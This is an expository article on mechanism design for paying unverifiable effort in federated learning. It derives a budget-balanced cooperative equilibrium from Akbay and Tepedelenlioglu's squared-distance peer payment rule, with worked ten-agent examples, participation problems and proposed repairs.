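# Paying for unverifiable effort by comparison with peers: budget balance and the cooperative equilibrium

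## Effort that the payer cannot check

When a payer cannot check how much work each person did, one remedy is to compare each person's answer with those of others who had the same task, and to pay more when the answers are closer together. We can use game theory to work out when such a rule gets the work done and how much it costs. For example, suppose a payer runs a server and asks ten agents each to average eight data points from a common source. Each agent sends back one average, and the payer cannot tell from an average whether the agent used eight points or one.

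Effort is unverifiable when the payer can neither observe its amount nor prove it afterwards. The case comes from *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Cost-Sensitive and Strategic Agents* (Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu, 2022), which studies federated learning, where many parties train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. Each data point yields a gradient, a list of numbers for adjusting the model, and each agent sends the payer an average of its gradients. In the paper's simulations, an agent who uses s points bears a cost of s + 1, so using eight points costs each agent 9 and all ten agents 90. The payer wants the true mean of the source, m. The average of s points has an expected squared error of σ²/s, where σ² is the noise in a single point, so an agent who uses one point instead of the eight requested sends an answer with eight times the expected squared error.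 The server in the simulations adjusted the model in steps sized for eight-point averages, and smaller samples slowed the training or made it diverge. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same problem.

A flat fee gives agents no reason to use more than one point. Suppose the payer offers 9 to anyone who sends an average. An agent who uses all eight points is left with 9 − 9 = 0, and one who uses a single point is left with 9 − 2 = 7. Raising the fee to 20 adds 11 to both figures, so the gap stays at 7. All ten agents therefore use one point, and at the original fee the payer spends 90 on work that cost the agents 20. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, similarly warn that people who are rewarded merely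 for taking part in online reviews may not take the time to answer carefully.

Examining each agent's own report more closely does not help much either. If the payer asks how many points the agent used, every agent will write "eight". If the payer instead applies a formula to the reported average, some report earns the most under that formula. An agent who is free to send anything can send that report without touching the data and earn at least as much as it would by working.

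A partial exception applies to agents who always send what they computed. The payer can pick any fixed point c and deduct money in proportion to the squared distance between the report and c. By the variance formula, the expected squared distance is ‖m − c‖² + σ²/s, and the term σ²/s shrinks as the agent works. But ‖m − c‖² depends on m, which the payer is paying to learn, so the payer cannot tell in advance whether the rule will overpay the agents or fall short of their costs. The other nine averages help because they provide an estimate of m that the tenth agent does not control.

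### The terms of the game

The *cost function* h gives the cost of each amount of work. Here h(s) = s + 1 for any positive number of points s, and h(0) = 0 because an agent may stay out. More generally, Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu assume that cost rises with s, that each further point costs at least as much as the one before, and that all agents have the same costs. The *signal* is what an agent learns by working, here the average, and the *report* is what the agent then sends.

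An agent's *expected payoff* is the expected payment minus the cost of the work:

u = E[R] − h(s)

where R is the payment and the expectation runs over the luck of the draw in everybody's samples. Writing the payoff this way assumes that agents care about average pay and are indifferent to how much it swings. That is a real restriction. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that existing rules rely on it, and that honest reporting may stop being an equilibrium for agents who value money in some other way.

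A *best response* is the number of points that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what the other nine have chosen. Ten choices form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the rest. No agent can then raise its expected payoff by changing only its own number of points, but several agents might still gain by changing theirs together.

A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the others do. Under the flat fee, using one point is dominant for agents who take part, because nobody else's choice affects the fee. Once pay depends on other people's reports, the best choice may depend on what they do. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) notes that most rules in this field aim only at an equilibrium. A few aim for a stronger guarantee. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) calls a rule "dominantly truthful"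 if honesty maximizes expected payment regardless of the other agents' strategies.

The last term is the *participation constraint*. An agent who stays out earns nothing and spends nothing, so under any payment rule, an agent will do the requested eight points only if the expected payment is at least 9.

### Output agreement and peer prediction

The simplest way to pay by comparison grew out of the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers look at the same picture, type words, and score when both have typed the same word. They cannot communicate and have only the picture in common, so the obvious choice is a word for something in it, even though nobody asks them to describe it. In four months 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) credits von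 Ahn and Dabbish with later coining the name *output agreement* and defines it generally as a mechanism in which two people answer the same query and are paid less the greater the distance between their answers. In the all-or-nothing version, an agent earns a fixed sum for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen peer and nothing otherwise. Agreement can take little effort, however. A program that Vojnovic and Weber (2009) helped to write matched its human partner on 69% of the game's images without analyzing them.

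*Peer prediction* can reward an honest report even when a peer's report is unlikely to match it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) considers product ratings. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to report a good one, with probability 0.54, so she will hide her bad experience if the payer rewards matching reports. The paper's solution is to turn her report into a forecast of another buyer's report and pay for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. With the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the other buyer's actual report. An honest bad rating then has an expected score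 of −0.69 and a false good one −0.75. The name "peer prediction" now covers all rules that score a report against other people's reports. These rules all need some dependence between what an agent sees and what the peer sees. Without it, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains.

Miller and colleagues began by separating the problem that people may not take the trouble to form an opinion from the problem that they may not report the opinion they formed. The two are easy to confuse because a single payment often has to address both. In the ten-agent case, an agent who averages one point and sends the result is honest but lazy. An agent who averages eight points and then shifts the answer towards what the others will probably send has done the work but misreported it. Waggoner and Chen give a mild example of misreporting from the ESP game,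 where a player who recognizes a woodcock types "bird" in case the partner does not know the species. Even honest reports may be impossible to check. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) studies surveys in which the analyst has no ground truth to compare the answers with, so respondents decide whether to take part and, separately, whether to tell the truth.

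Results differ in whether they address laziness, lying, or both. Witt and colleagues want clients both to train their models and to communicate the results honestly. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes work on effort as adding a further goal to truthful reporting. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) separates the two requirements in a proof. An agent who has looked at the task expects to earn more than the cost of looking if it reports honestly and less than that cost if it lies, while an agent who reports without looking earns zero or less on average. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) assumes that agents truthfully report whatever their effort has shown them. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu assume this too, since their agents choose how many points to use and then send the average they computed, so their theorem covers laziness but not lying.

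### A cooperative equilibrium at the cost of the work

Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu call an agent's choice cooperative if the agent uses the sample size the payer requested, written ν, which is eight in this case. A payment rule has a *cooperative equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to use ν points. If nine agents each use eight points, the tenth cannot expect to gain by using seven or nine, or by staying out. The definition allows other equilibria, including uninformative ones, in which the agents settle on reports that reveal nothing about the task.

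They call a rule budget balanced if, in a cooperative equilibrium, "no agent is rewarded more than his cost". The formula that goes with these words is an equality:

E[R] = h(ν) when every agent uses ν points

For the ten agents, that means an expected payment of exactly 9 each. The wording rules out paying more, and the participation constraint rules out paying less, because an agent who expected less than 9 would not take part. The payer therefore gets the work at the lowest price that voluntary agents will accept. Each agent's expected payoff is zero, the same as if they had not taken part. The equilibrium still holds because a tie counts as a best response, but the payoff gives agents no positive reason to take part.

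Budget balance in this sense holds on average. An agent's payment in a given round depends on which points landed in ten different samples, so it can be above or below 9, and the total bill need not be 90. In the simulations, which Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu repeated 250 times, an agent who used eight points received 9, and an agent who used two, four or sixteen received less than the work had cost. The property's full name is budget balance *in expectation*, which distinguishes it from stricter uses of the phrase, such as Miller and colleagues' requirement that payments sum to zero.

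### Slope and level

A payment rule of this kind first turns the comparison with peers into a score and then turns the score into money. In the linear form that *Spot Check Equivalence* sets out,

payment = a × score + b

the number a fixes the *slope*, meaning how fast expected pay rises as the agent does more work, and b fixes the *level*, meaning how much the agent receives on average once the slope is in place.

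In the ten-agent case, each extra data point costs the agent 1. The agent would skip the eighth point if it raised expected pay by only 0.50, and would use a ninth, more than the payer asked for, if that raised expected pay by 2. For eight to be the best response, expected pay must rise at a rate of exactly 1 at eight points, faster below eight and more slowly above. The constant *b* affects only whether the agent takes part, because the agent receives it however many points it uses. The payer can therefore choose *a* first, to get the right amount of work, and then choose *b* so that expected pay at eight points is 9. Basing the score on squared distance from the other agents' average is one way to make expected pay rise in this pattern.

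The separation goes back to Miller and colleagues, who multiply their scores by one constant to make effort worthwhile and add another to make participation worthwhile. They observe that the added constant does not change the incentive to work or to be honest. They also show that the payer can induce any sample size by choosing the right multiplier, provided that a larger sample raises the expected score at a diminishing rate and the cost of sampling meets some regularity conditions.

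In their product example, suppose that forming an opinion costs a buyer 1, and that the other buyers form theirs and report honestly. By their formulas, a buyer who does the same has an expected logarithmic score of −0.632, while one who skips the work and reports "good" has an expected score of −0.656. The gap of 0.024 is much too small to cover the cost of 1. If the payer multiplies every score by 50, the gap grows to about 1.21 and the work becomes worthwhile, but both buyers now expect to lose more than 31. If the payer also adds 32.61 to every payment, the buyer who works receives 1 on average, exactly the cost, and the one who skips the work loses 0.21 on average. Individual payments are much larger than these averages. A buyer who reports "good" receives 15.59 if the peer also reports "good", and has to pay 29.55 if the peer reports "bad".

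## A payment rule based on distance from the other agents' answers

Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu score each agent by the squared distance between its report and the mean of the other reports, because an agent that averages more data points tends to give a report closer to the others. A single formula sets both the slope and the level of pay.

### The model

The payer trains a model over many rounds with the help of K agents. In each round, the payer sends everyone the current model and asks for a gradient averaged over ν data points. Each agent chooses a *minibatch size* s, the number of points it will actually use. An agent that chooses s = 0 stays out of the round. Otherwise, it draws s points, computes the gradient for each and sends back the average, g. The payer adjusts the model, pays the agents and starts the next round. The theorem concerns a single round, in which agents choose their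 sizes without seeing one another's choices.

Here the true mean, m, is the true gradient. A gradient has many entries, so σ² is the sum of a single point's expected squared errors across all of them. The average of s points has an expected squared error of σ²/s, so early points help more than late ones. Going from one point to two reduces the error by σ²/2, while going from seven to eight reduces it by σ²/56.

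The payer knows the agents' common cost function, h(s). The rule also uses h′(s), the *marginal cost*, which is the rate at which cost rises with sample size. When h(s) = s + 1, as in the ten-agent case, the marginal cost is 1 at every positive size.

### What each term of the rule does

Write ḡ for the mean of the other K − 1 reports. The agent receives

R = h(ν) + h′(ν) × [νK/(K − 1) − (ν²/σ²) × ‖g − ḡ‖²]

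The first term, h(ν), repays the cost of the requested work. The squared-distance term is a deduction, and its multiplier, h′(ν)ν²/σ², makes expected pay rise as fast as cost at the requested size. Even an agent who does all the work will differ from the others by chance, so the remaining term, h′(ν)νK/(K − 1), gives back the average deduction of an agent who used ν points.

With ten agents, eight requested points and h(s) = s + 1, the formula becomes

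R = 9 + 8.89 − (64/σ²) × ‖g − ḡ‖²

An agent whose report equals the mean of the other nine receives 17.89, the highest possible payment. When everyone uses eight points, the squared distance averages 0.139σ², and an agent at that distance receives 9. At twice that squared distance the agent receives 0.11, and slightly farther away it owes the payer money.

The payer could instead compare each agent with one randomly chosen peer, as many peer-prediction rules do. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025), for example, describes a rule that pays an agent more the closer its model's performance on new data is to that of a random peer's model. In the ten-agent case, using a single peer would give the same incentive to work, because the peer's error does not depend on the agent's own sample size, but payments would vary more. If reports are single numbers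 with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a compliant agent's payment has a standard deviation of 12.6 when the payer uses the mean of nine peers, and 22.6 when the payer uses one peer and adjusts the constant to match.

### Why the requested size is a best response

Suppose that the other K − 1 agents each use ν points and send what they computed. Write the agent's report as m + e and the mean of the others as m + f, where e and f are errors that average to zero. The true gradient then cancels out of the distance:

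‖g − ḡ‖² = ‖e − f‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·f + ‖f‖²

The expected value of ‖e‖² is σ²/s. The mean of the others is in effect an average of (K − 1)ν independent points, so the expected value of ‖f‖² is σ²/((K − 1)ν). The product e·f averages to zero because the agent's errors are independent of the others' errors. Therefore

E‖g − ḡ‖² = σ²/s + σ²/((K − 1)ν)

Unlike the expected distance from a fixed point, this does not depend on m.

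To get from distance to money, multiply the expected squared distance by ν²/σ², which gives ν²/s + ν/(K − 1). Subtracting this from νK/(K − 1) leaves ν − ν²/s, or ν(1 − ν/s). The agent's expected payoff is then

u(s) = h(ν) + νh′(ν)(1 − ν/s) − h(s)

Neither K nor σ² appears here, so the number of agents and the noise in the data do not affect the incentive, provided the payer has put the correct values into the rule.

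The next step is to find the size that maximizes u. For s above zero, its derivative is

u′(s) = h′(ν)ν²/s² − h′(s)

The first part is the extra expected pay from using slightly more data, and the second is the extra cost. They are equal at s = ν. As s grows, the extra pay shrinks and the extra cost never falls, so the agent gains by using more data when s is below ν and less when s is above it. The second derivative of u, −2ν²h′(ν)/s³ − h″(s), is negative at every positive s because h′(ν) is positive and h″(s) is at least zero, so u is concave and has a single peak at ν.

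At the peak, the factor 1 − ν/s is zero and the payoff is h(ν) − h(ν) = 0. Staying out also yields zero, so no choice gives the agent more than ν does. The proof has to compare these two payoffs directly because the cost may jump when an agent starts to take part, as it does from 0 to above 1 when h(s) = s + 1, and the derivative does not capture that jump. The same holds for each of the K agents, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to use ν points. Each agent's expected payment is then h(ν), which is budget balance in expectation.

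The assumption that marginal cost never falls is stronger than necessary. The derivative equals [ν²h′(ν) − s²h′(s)]/s², which changes sign only at ν if s²h′(s) increases with s. Marginal cost can therefore fall, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/s². The rule would still work for a cost of √s, for example.

The payer needs this precise match between pay and cost because effort can take many values. If a payer who wants exactly eight points used a steeper rule than necessary, agents would use nine or ten. Witt and colleagues treat effort as all or nothing, so a client either trains its model or does not. The payer then only has to make expected pay for training exceed expected pay for idling by more than the cost of training.

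### The ten-agent case

With the costs in the simulations, the expected payoff simplifies to

u(s) = 16 − 64/s − s = −(s − 8)²/s

for any positive s. The formulas give these averages when the other nine agents use eight points each:

| Points used | Expected payment | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stays out) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −15 | 3 | −18 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
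| 16 | 13 | 17 | −4 |

An agent who uses two points instead of eight saves 6 in costs, but its expected payment falls by 24. An agent who uses sixteen is paid more for the extra precision, but not enough to cover the extra work. When marginal cost is constant, using half the requested number of points loses the agent as much as using double.

An agent who uses seven points instead of eight loses only 0.14 on average, and one who uses nine loses 0.11. These losses are much smaller than the random swings in pay, so an agent who tried different numbers of points would need many rounds to discover that eight is better than seven, though an agent who knows the formula can work it out immediately.

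The agent prefers eight points to any other positive number but is indifferent between eight and none. The payer can break the tie by adding a small bonus for taking part. A bonus of 0.10 per agent costs 1 per round for ten agents and leaves eight as the best positive number, because the agent receives the same bonus for any positive number of points. The payer then spends slightly more than the work costs, so the budget no longer balances exactly in the sense Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu use.

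### What the simulations test

Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu first simulated a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, with ten agents and 100 dimensions. In this simulation, only the requested eight points earned enough to cover their cost, as the theorem predicts. In a second simulation, they trained a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on health-survey data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

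The first simulation is mainly a check on the formula. The researchers set the sample sizes themselves and had the other agents comply, so the average payments should match the algebra if the algebra is right. The simulations also go somewhat beyond the theorem, because they use an estimate of σ² instead of the true value. The survey data also show that the method can run on real data. But no agent in either simulation looked for a way to earn more, so the results don't show whether real participants would settle on eight points, or whether they would try something the model does not allow, such as sending a made-up gradient.

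### Choosing how much work to request

The theorem holds for any ν, so the payer still has to decide how many points to request from each agent. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu compared requests from 1 to 16 points. Larger requests made the model converge in fewer rounds but raised the payment in each round. With ten agents and h(s) = s + 1, the expected total payment per round is 10(ν + 1), or 20 for one point each and 170 for sixteen. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu left open the best choice of ν.

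An exact theory of linear regression helps to show what the answer depends on. Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, considers a model with N weights that learns from B fresh examples in each round. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, that the outputs contain no noise, and that the payer adjusts the model in steps of the size that gives the fastest convergence. Each round then removes a fraction B/(N + B + 1) of the expected squared error that remains in the weights. Ten agents with ν points each supply B = 10ν examples. Combining this fraction with the cost function gives the following figures for 100 weights, which are a calculation and not a result from either paper:

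| Points per agent, ν | Error removed per round | Rounds to remove 99% of the error | Payment per round | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 49 | 20 | 980 |
| 2 | 17% | 26 | 30 | 780 |
| 4 | 28% | 14 | 50 | 700 |
| 8 | 44% | 8 | 90 | 720 |
| 16 | 61% | 5 | 170 | 850 |

Four points per agent is the cheapest of these requests, and eight costs only slightly more while finishing in little more than half the rounds. Small requests use less data in total (490 points at ν = 1 against 800 at ν = 16), but they are expensive because each agent bears a fixed cost of 1 whenever it takes part. Without that fixed cost, one point each would be the cheapest request and the slowest. Noise in the outputs favours somewhat larger requests. At the fastest step size, Valeyre's formulas imply that the error eventually levels off at N/(N + B + 1) times the noise variance, which is 0.90 times for ν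 = 1 and 0.55 times for ν = 8.

The same trade-off appears in larger models. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a curve that relates the number of training steps to the number of examples:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps, E is the number of examples, and S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers of each that could reach the same performance. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. The theory predicts this size from the ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared length. In tests on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, the prediction had the right order of magnitude.

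For the regression in the table, their simplest formula gives a critical batch of N + 1 = 101 examples, or about ten per agent. Valeyre's convergence rates imply the same figure. A payer who cares about both time and money might therefore ask each agent for about eight or ten examples. McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical size tends to grow as a model improves, which suggests asking for small samples early in training and larger ones later. The payment rule allows this because the payer can change ν every round.

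### The assumptions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that all agents have the same costs, that the payer knows these costs and σ², and that everyone's data are independent samples from one distribution. It also assumes that agents send the gradients they computed and care only about average pay, and that the other agents use the requested number of points. Some of these assumptions affect how much work an agent chooses to do, while others mainly affect whether it takes part.

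An agent's costs affect both whether it takes part and how many points it uses. Suppose one of the ten agents pays 2 for each point instead of 1, while the payer still uses h(s) = s + 1. If the agent took part, its best choice would be six points, but it would lose 6.67 on average, so it stays out. An agent who pays only 0.50 per point would use eleven and earn 4.68 more than its costs. Identical costs are a common simplification in this field. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* also gives all agents the same marginal cost of producing data.

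The payer needs σ² to set the multiplier, and σ² can change during training. In the noise-free regression above, σ² shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so the payer would need a new estimate every round.

If an agent's data come from a different source, its true gradient differs from the others' by some vector δ. This raises the expected squared distance by ‖δ‖² and, in the ten-agent case, lowers the agent's average payment by 64‖δ‖²/σ². A difference of a quarter of σ reduces the payment by 4 per round. The loss is the same at every sample size, so eight points would still be the agent's best positive choice, but it does better by staying out. The rule can therefore drive away participants with unusual data, even when the payer wants the model to learn from that data.

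Real datasets often divide along such lines. The CDC conducts its Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System by telephone in all 50 US states, and the 2020 data contain 401,958 rows, according to *BRFSS 2020 Heart Disease Dataset(Cleaned Version)*. If each agent held the answers from one state, differences in health between the states would lower the agents' pay. The payer could avoid this by assigning rows to agents at random, but only if it already held the data.

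The proof relies on an error of exactly σ²/s, which, as McCandlish and colleagues note, is strictly true only for independent draws from the same distribution. If agents draw without replacement from a dataset of D points, the variance scales with 1/s − 1/D instead. Suppose the ten agents each draw without replacement from the same 100 points. Eight is still the best sample size, because the 1/D term does not depend on s, but the reports lie closer together. The expected payment therefore rises from 9 to 9.71, so the payer pays 8% too much for the requested work.

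Correlation within an agent's own sample has the opposite effect. Each agent might, for example, collect all its points on one day, so that the points share some error. If any two points in a sample have a correlation of 0.1, while different agents' samples remain independent, the expected payment for eight points falls from 9 to 2.78. Eight is still the best number of points for an agent that takes part, but every agent would rather stay out.

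The assumption that agents care only about average pay is especially important when their expected profit is zero, because an agent who dislikes risk then gets no compensation for the swings in its payment and strictly prefers to stay out. In the example with single-number reports and Gaussian noise, the payment has an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 12.6. Reports with many entries can reduce the swings. With ten entries whose errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation falls to about 4.

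The form of the payment can also affect whether agents aim for the highest expected score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* gives the examples of workers who receive a bonus only above a cutoff and students who care about their letter grade, not the underlying score. The paper's simplest remedy is to turn the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. An agent who prefers winning to losing then wants the highest expected score, whatever its attitude to risk. But this requires scores with a lower and an upper limit, and squared distance has no upper limit. The payer would have to cap the deduction. That would change how expected pay rises with effort, so the payer would then have to recalculate the multiplier and the constant.

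The theorem does not cover lying, so it does not rule out that an agent could earn more by guessing the others' average than by computing its own. The expected payment covers the cost of eight points only if the other nine agents also use eight points each, because smaller samples would make ḡ noisier and increase the average deduction.

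## How the best choice depends on what the others do

The proof that eight points is a best response assumed that the other nine agents also choose eight points each. If they choose other numbers, eight is still the best choice for an agent that takes part, but the agent may do better by staying out.

### Other agents' effort changes the level of pay

Suppose that n other agents take part and that agent i among them uses sᵢ points. The mean of their reports has an expected squared error of (σ²/n²) × Σ(1/sᵢ), where the sum runs over those n agents. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu derive an agent's expected payoff for any choices by the others. Their formula rearranges to

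u = [h(ν) + νh′(ν)(1 − ν/s) − h(s)] + h′(ν) × [ν/(K − 1) − (ν²/n²) × Σ(1/sᵢ)]

The first bracket is the payoff from the earlier proof and depends only on the agent's own size, s. The second term depends on the other agents, not on s, and is zero when all K − 1 of them use ν points. An agent that takes part can influence only the first bracket, so it prefers s = ν whatever positive sizes the others choose.

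The two parts separate because the errors are independent, so a noisier reference adds the same amount to the deduction whether the agent used one point or sixteen. In the ten-agent case, with eight points requested, the formula gives these payoffs:

| Each of the nine others uses | Payoff from 4 points | Payoff from 8 points | Payoff from 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −6.67 | −2.67 | −6.67 |
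| 4 points | −4.89 | −0.89 | −4.89 |
| 8 points | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 16 points | −3.56 | 0.44 | −3.56 |

Each row is the row for eight points shifted up or down by a constant, because the distance is squared. When a payer rewards exact matches instead, a careless peer also weakens the incentive to work.

### A dominant strategy for those who take part

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, built a more general payment rule on the same separation. Their payer wants to estimate an unknown function, such as the straight line that relates the size of a house to its price. The payer gives each worker one input, x, and asks for the value of the function there. A worker who spends effort e returns an answer y that is correct on average and has variance v(e), which falls with effort at a diminishing rate. Effort is in units of money,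 so e is also the cost of the work. The payment is

c − d × (y − ŷ)²

where ŷ is the payer's own prediction for x, fitted to the other workers' answers only. The workers therefore don't have to answer the same question.

If G is the expected squared error of ŷ, a worker's expected payoff is c − d × [v(e) + G] − e. G depends on the other workers' efforts but not on e, so it drops out when the worker looks for the best effort. What remains is the first-order condition −d × v′(e) = 1. To make the requested effort e\* the solution, the payer sets

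d = −1/v′(e\*)

This is a positive number, because variance falls as effort rises. The payer then chooses the constant so that expected pay equals effort:

c = d × [v(e\*) + G\*] + e\*

where G\* is the value of G when all the other workers supply the effort requested of them. In the ten-agent case, an effort of e buys e − 1 points, so v(e) = σ²/(e − 1). Requesting an effort of 9 gives d = 64/σ² and c = 17.89, the same numbers as in Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu's rule.

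Cai and colleagues prove that these payments produce a unique dominant strategy equilibrium, in which every worker supplies the requested effort and has an expected surplus of zero. Their theorem covers linear and polynomial regression, and any other estimator whose expected squared error depends on the answers only through their variances. Workers may differ in how much accuracy they get from their effort, since the payer sets c and d separately for each. The payer does as well as if she could dictate everyone's effort and reimburse exactly what it cost.

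This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, because using eight points is each agent's best choice whatever the other nine do. Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2015) prove a similar result in *Budget-Constrained Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors in Averaging Based Estimation*, where the payer compares each sensor's report with the average of all reports. They point out that the requested effort remains best for each sensor even if some of the others are faulty, although sensors might still gain by colluding.

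However, "dominant" describes only the choice of effort, not the decision to join. Cai and colleagues define dominance by comparing the efforts open to workers who have already joined. They handle participation in a separate definition, which requires expected pay to cover effort when everyone supplies the equilibrium efforts. They note in a footnote that workers need to know about one another's accuracy only to decide whether to take part.

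The theorem also assumes honest reports. A worker in the model chooses only how much effort to make, and the payer receives whatever answer that effort produced. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of payment and states that a data source "cannot arbitrarily manipulate the reported value". An earlier paper by the same group, *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (2017), shows that a source never gains by adding noise to a finished measurement, because noise increases the expected distance from the reference. This result doesn't cover biased or invented answers, which need a separate analysis.

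A second payer can change the slope even though other agents cannot. Data are easy to copy, so an agent may sell the same report twice, and its effort then depends on the sum of the two payers' multipliers. If another payer offered the ten agents the same rule for the same averages, each would use eleven points instead of eight. According to the 2019 paper, competition between such buyers has either no equilibrium or infinitely many, partly because nothing determines how they should divide the cost.

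### The decision to take part

If an agent joins and uses the requested number of points, its payoff is just the second term of the payoff formula. When the other nine agents use four points each, this agent loses an average of 0.89 per round, so an agent that expects the others to be lazy should stay out.

Absent agents can do more damage than lazy ones. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu's rule gives back the average deduction for a comparison with K − 1 compliant peers, and K does not change when fewer turn up. With n compliant peers, a compliant agent's expected payoff is

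νh′(ν) × [1/(K − 1) − 1/n]

This is −0.11 with eight peers and −1.11 with four. With one peer it is −7.11, because the reference is then a single eight-point average.

In regression, how much the others' choices affect a worker's pay also depends on where the payer has placed that worker. Suppose three workers estimate a straight line at x = 0, 1 and 2, and each sends an eight-point average on the terms above. The payer predicts the middle worker's answer by averaging the two neighbors' answers. To predict an end worker's answer, the payer has to extrapolate from the other two, which makes the error variance ten times as large. The multiplier d is the same for both, but c is 21 for the middle worker and 57 for the end worker. If the other two workers use four points each instead of eight, the middle worker loses 4 on average and the end worker loses 40.

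With exact budget balance, participation in the ten-agent case can collapse. When everyone complies, each agent is indifferent between taking part and staying out. If one stays out, the other nine each expect to lose 0.11 and would rather leave too, and the loss grows with each departure. If agents don't randomize, the rule has only two equilibria, one where all ten use eight points and one where nobody takes part. This is because anyone who takes part alongside others wants to use eight points, and any group smaller than ten loses money.

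The equilibrium in which nobody takes part is the more stable of the two. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu pay a lone participant nothing, because there is no other report to compare with. An agent that joined alone would therefore lose at least 2, the cost of a single point, whereas an agent that left the cooperative equilibrium would lose nothing.

A similar equilibrium can arise even without payments. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) studies agents that join a federation to get a better model from pooled data. Nobody joining is always an equilibrium, because an agent that joins alone has only its own data to learn from. But a lone joiner does no worse than it would by training outside the federation, so this equilibrium is easier to leave than the one in the payment game.

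### Repairs

The simplest repair is to replace K in the rule with the number of agents that actually take part, which the payer can see. An agent cannot change this number by using more or fewer points, so the incentive to use eight is unaffected. Compliant participants now expect exactly zero in any group of two or more. The change adds nothing to the payer's costs when all ten take part, and in smaller groups the payer still spends 9 per participant on average. Payments vary more in small groups, and with two participants each agent is again compared with a single peer.

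This stops the unraveling but creates new equilibria. Outsiders are indifferent about joining, so any group of two or more whose members each use eight data points is now an equilibrium, and the payer might get 16 data points per round instead of 80. Paying slightly more than cost solves this, because every outsider then gains by joining a compliant group.

*Active systems theory*, a Soviet and Russian school of research on incentives, treats the same tie in a simpler setting where the payer can see what agents do. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), its standard solution pays an agent exactly its cost and relies on a "benevolence hypothesis", under which an indifferent agent follows the plan. A payer who doubts this can add an arbitrarily small bonus. When effort is unverifiable, a small bonus is enough only if the others also work. A margin of 0.10 per agent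 does not cover the 0.13 that a compliant agent loses if the other nine use seven points each. To protect the agent, the margin must be 0.89, or about 10% of the cost of the work, if the others use four points each, and 6.22, or 69%, if they use one point each.

A margin also matters when agents judge a scheme by their running total. Suppose an agent's expected profit is zero in every round and it quits once its accumulated losses reach some limit. Its total is a random walk with no upward drift, so it will eventually quit, however large the limit is. With a positive margin, it has some chance of never reaching the limit.

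Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, studied running losses in a different scheme, where clients compare the federation with training alone. After 200 rounds, between 79% and 100% of clients were still worse off than if they had trained alone. The researchers tried cutting each client's contribution whenever its accumulated loss was about to exceed a tolerance, but at small tolerances, contributions collapsed in 56 of 57 runs. Their remedy is to suspend the limit for an announced number of rounds at the start. They prove that clients stay within the limit afterwards, but the proof assumes that every client is strictly better off in equilibrium than alone. Exact budget balance does not provide this.

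A more thorough repair is to compensate each agent for the noise in the others' reports. The payer can estimate that noise from how widely the reports are spread. Let

V = Σ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² / (n(n − 1))

where the sum again runs over the n other participants. The expected value of V is exactly (σ²/n²) × Σ(1/sᵢ), even if they all use different sizes. Subtracting V from the squared distance gives

R = h(ν) + h′(ν) × [ν − (ν²/σ²) × (‖g − ḡ‖² − V)]

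This variant is a calculation from the formulas above. It removes the second term of the payoff, so an agent that uses eight points has an expected payoff of zero whatever positive sizes the others choose, and a margin of 0.10 is enough to make joining strictly better than staying out. For single-number reports with Gaussian noise, the correction adds less than 0.01 to the standard deviation of pay with ten participants and 0.9 with three. It needs at least three participants, because a single peer's report has no spread. For ridge regression, which is biased, Cai and colleagues similarly add a term computed from the other workers' answers to cancel the bias in expected pay.

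*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) redistributes the penalties instead. The players are competitors who train a model together and might sabotage one another. Each player pays a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its report and the average of all reports, and the server divides the money equally among the other players. When everyone is honest, the expected net penalty is zero. With two players the scheme has no effect, because both are equally far from the average and the penalties cancel.

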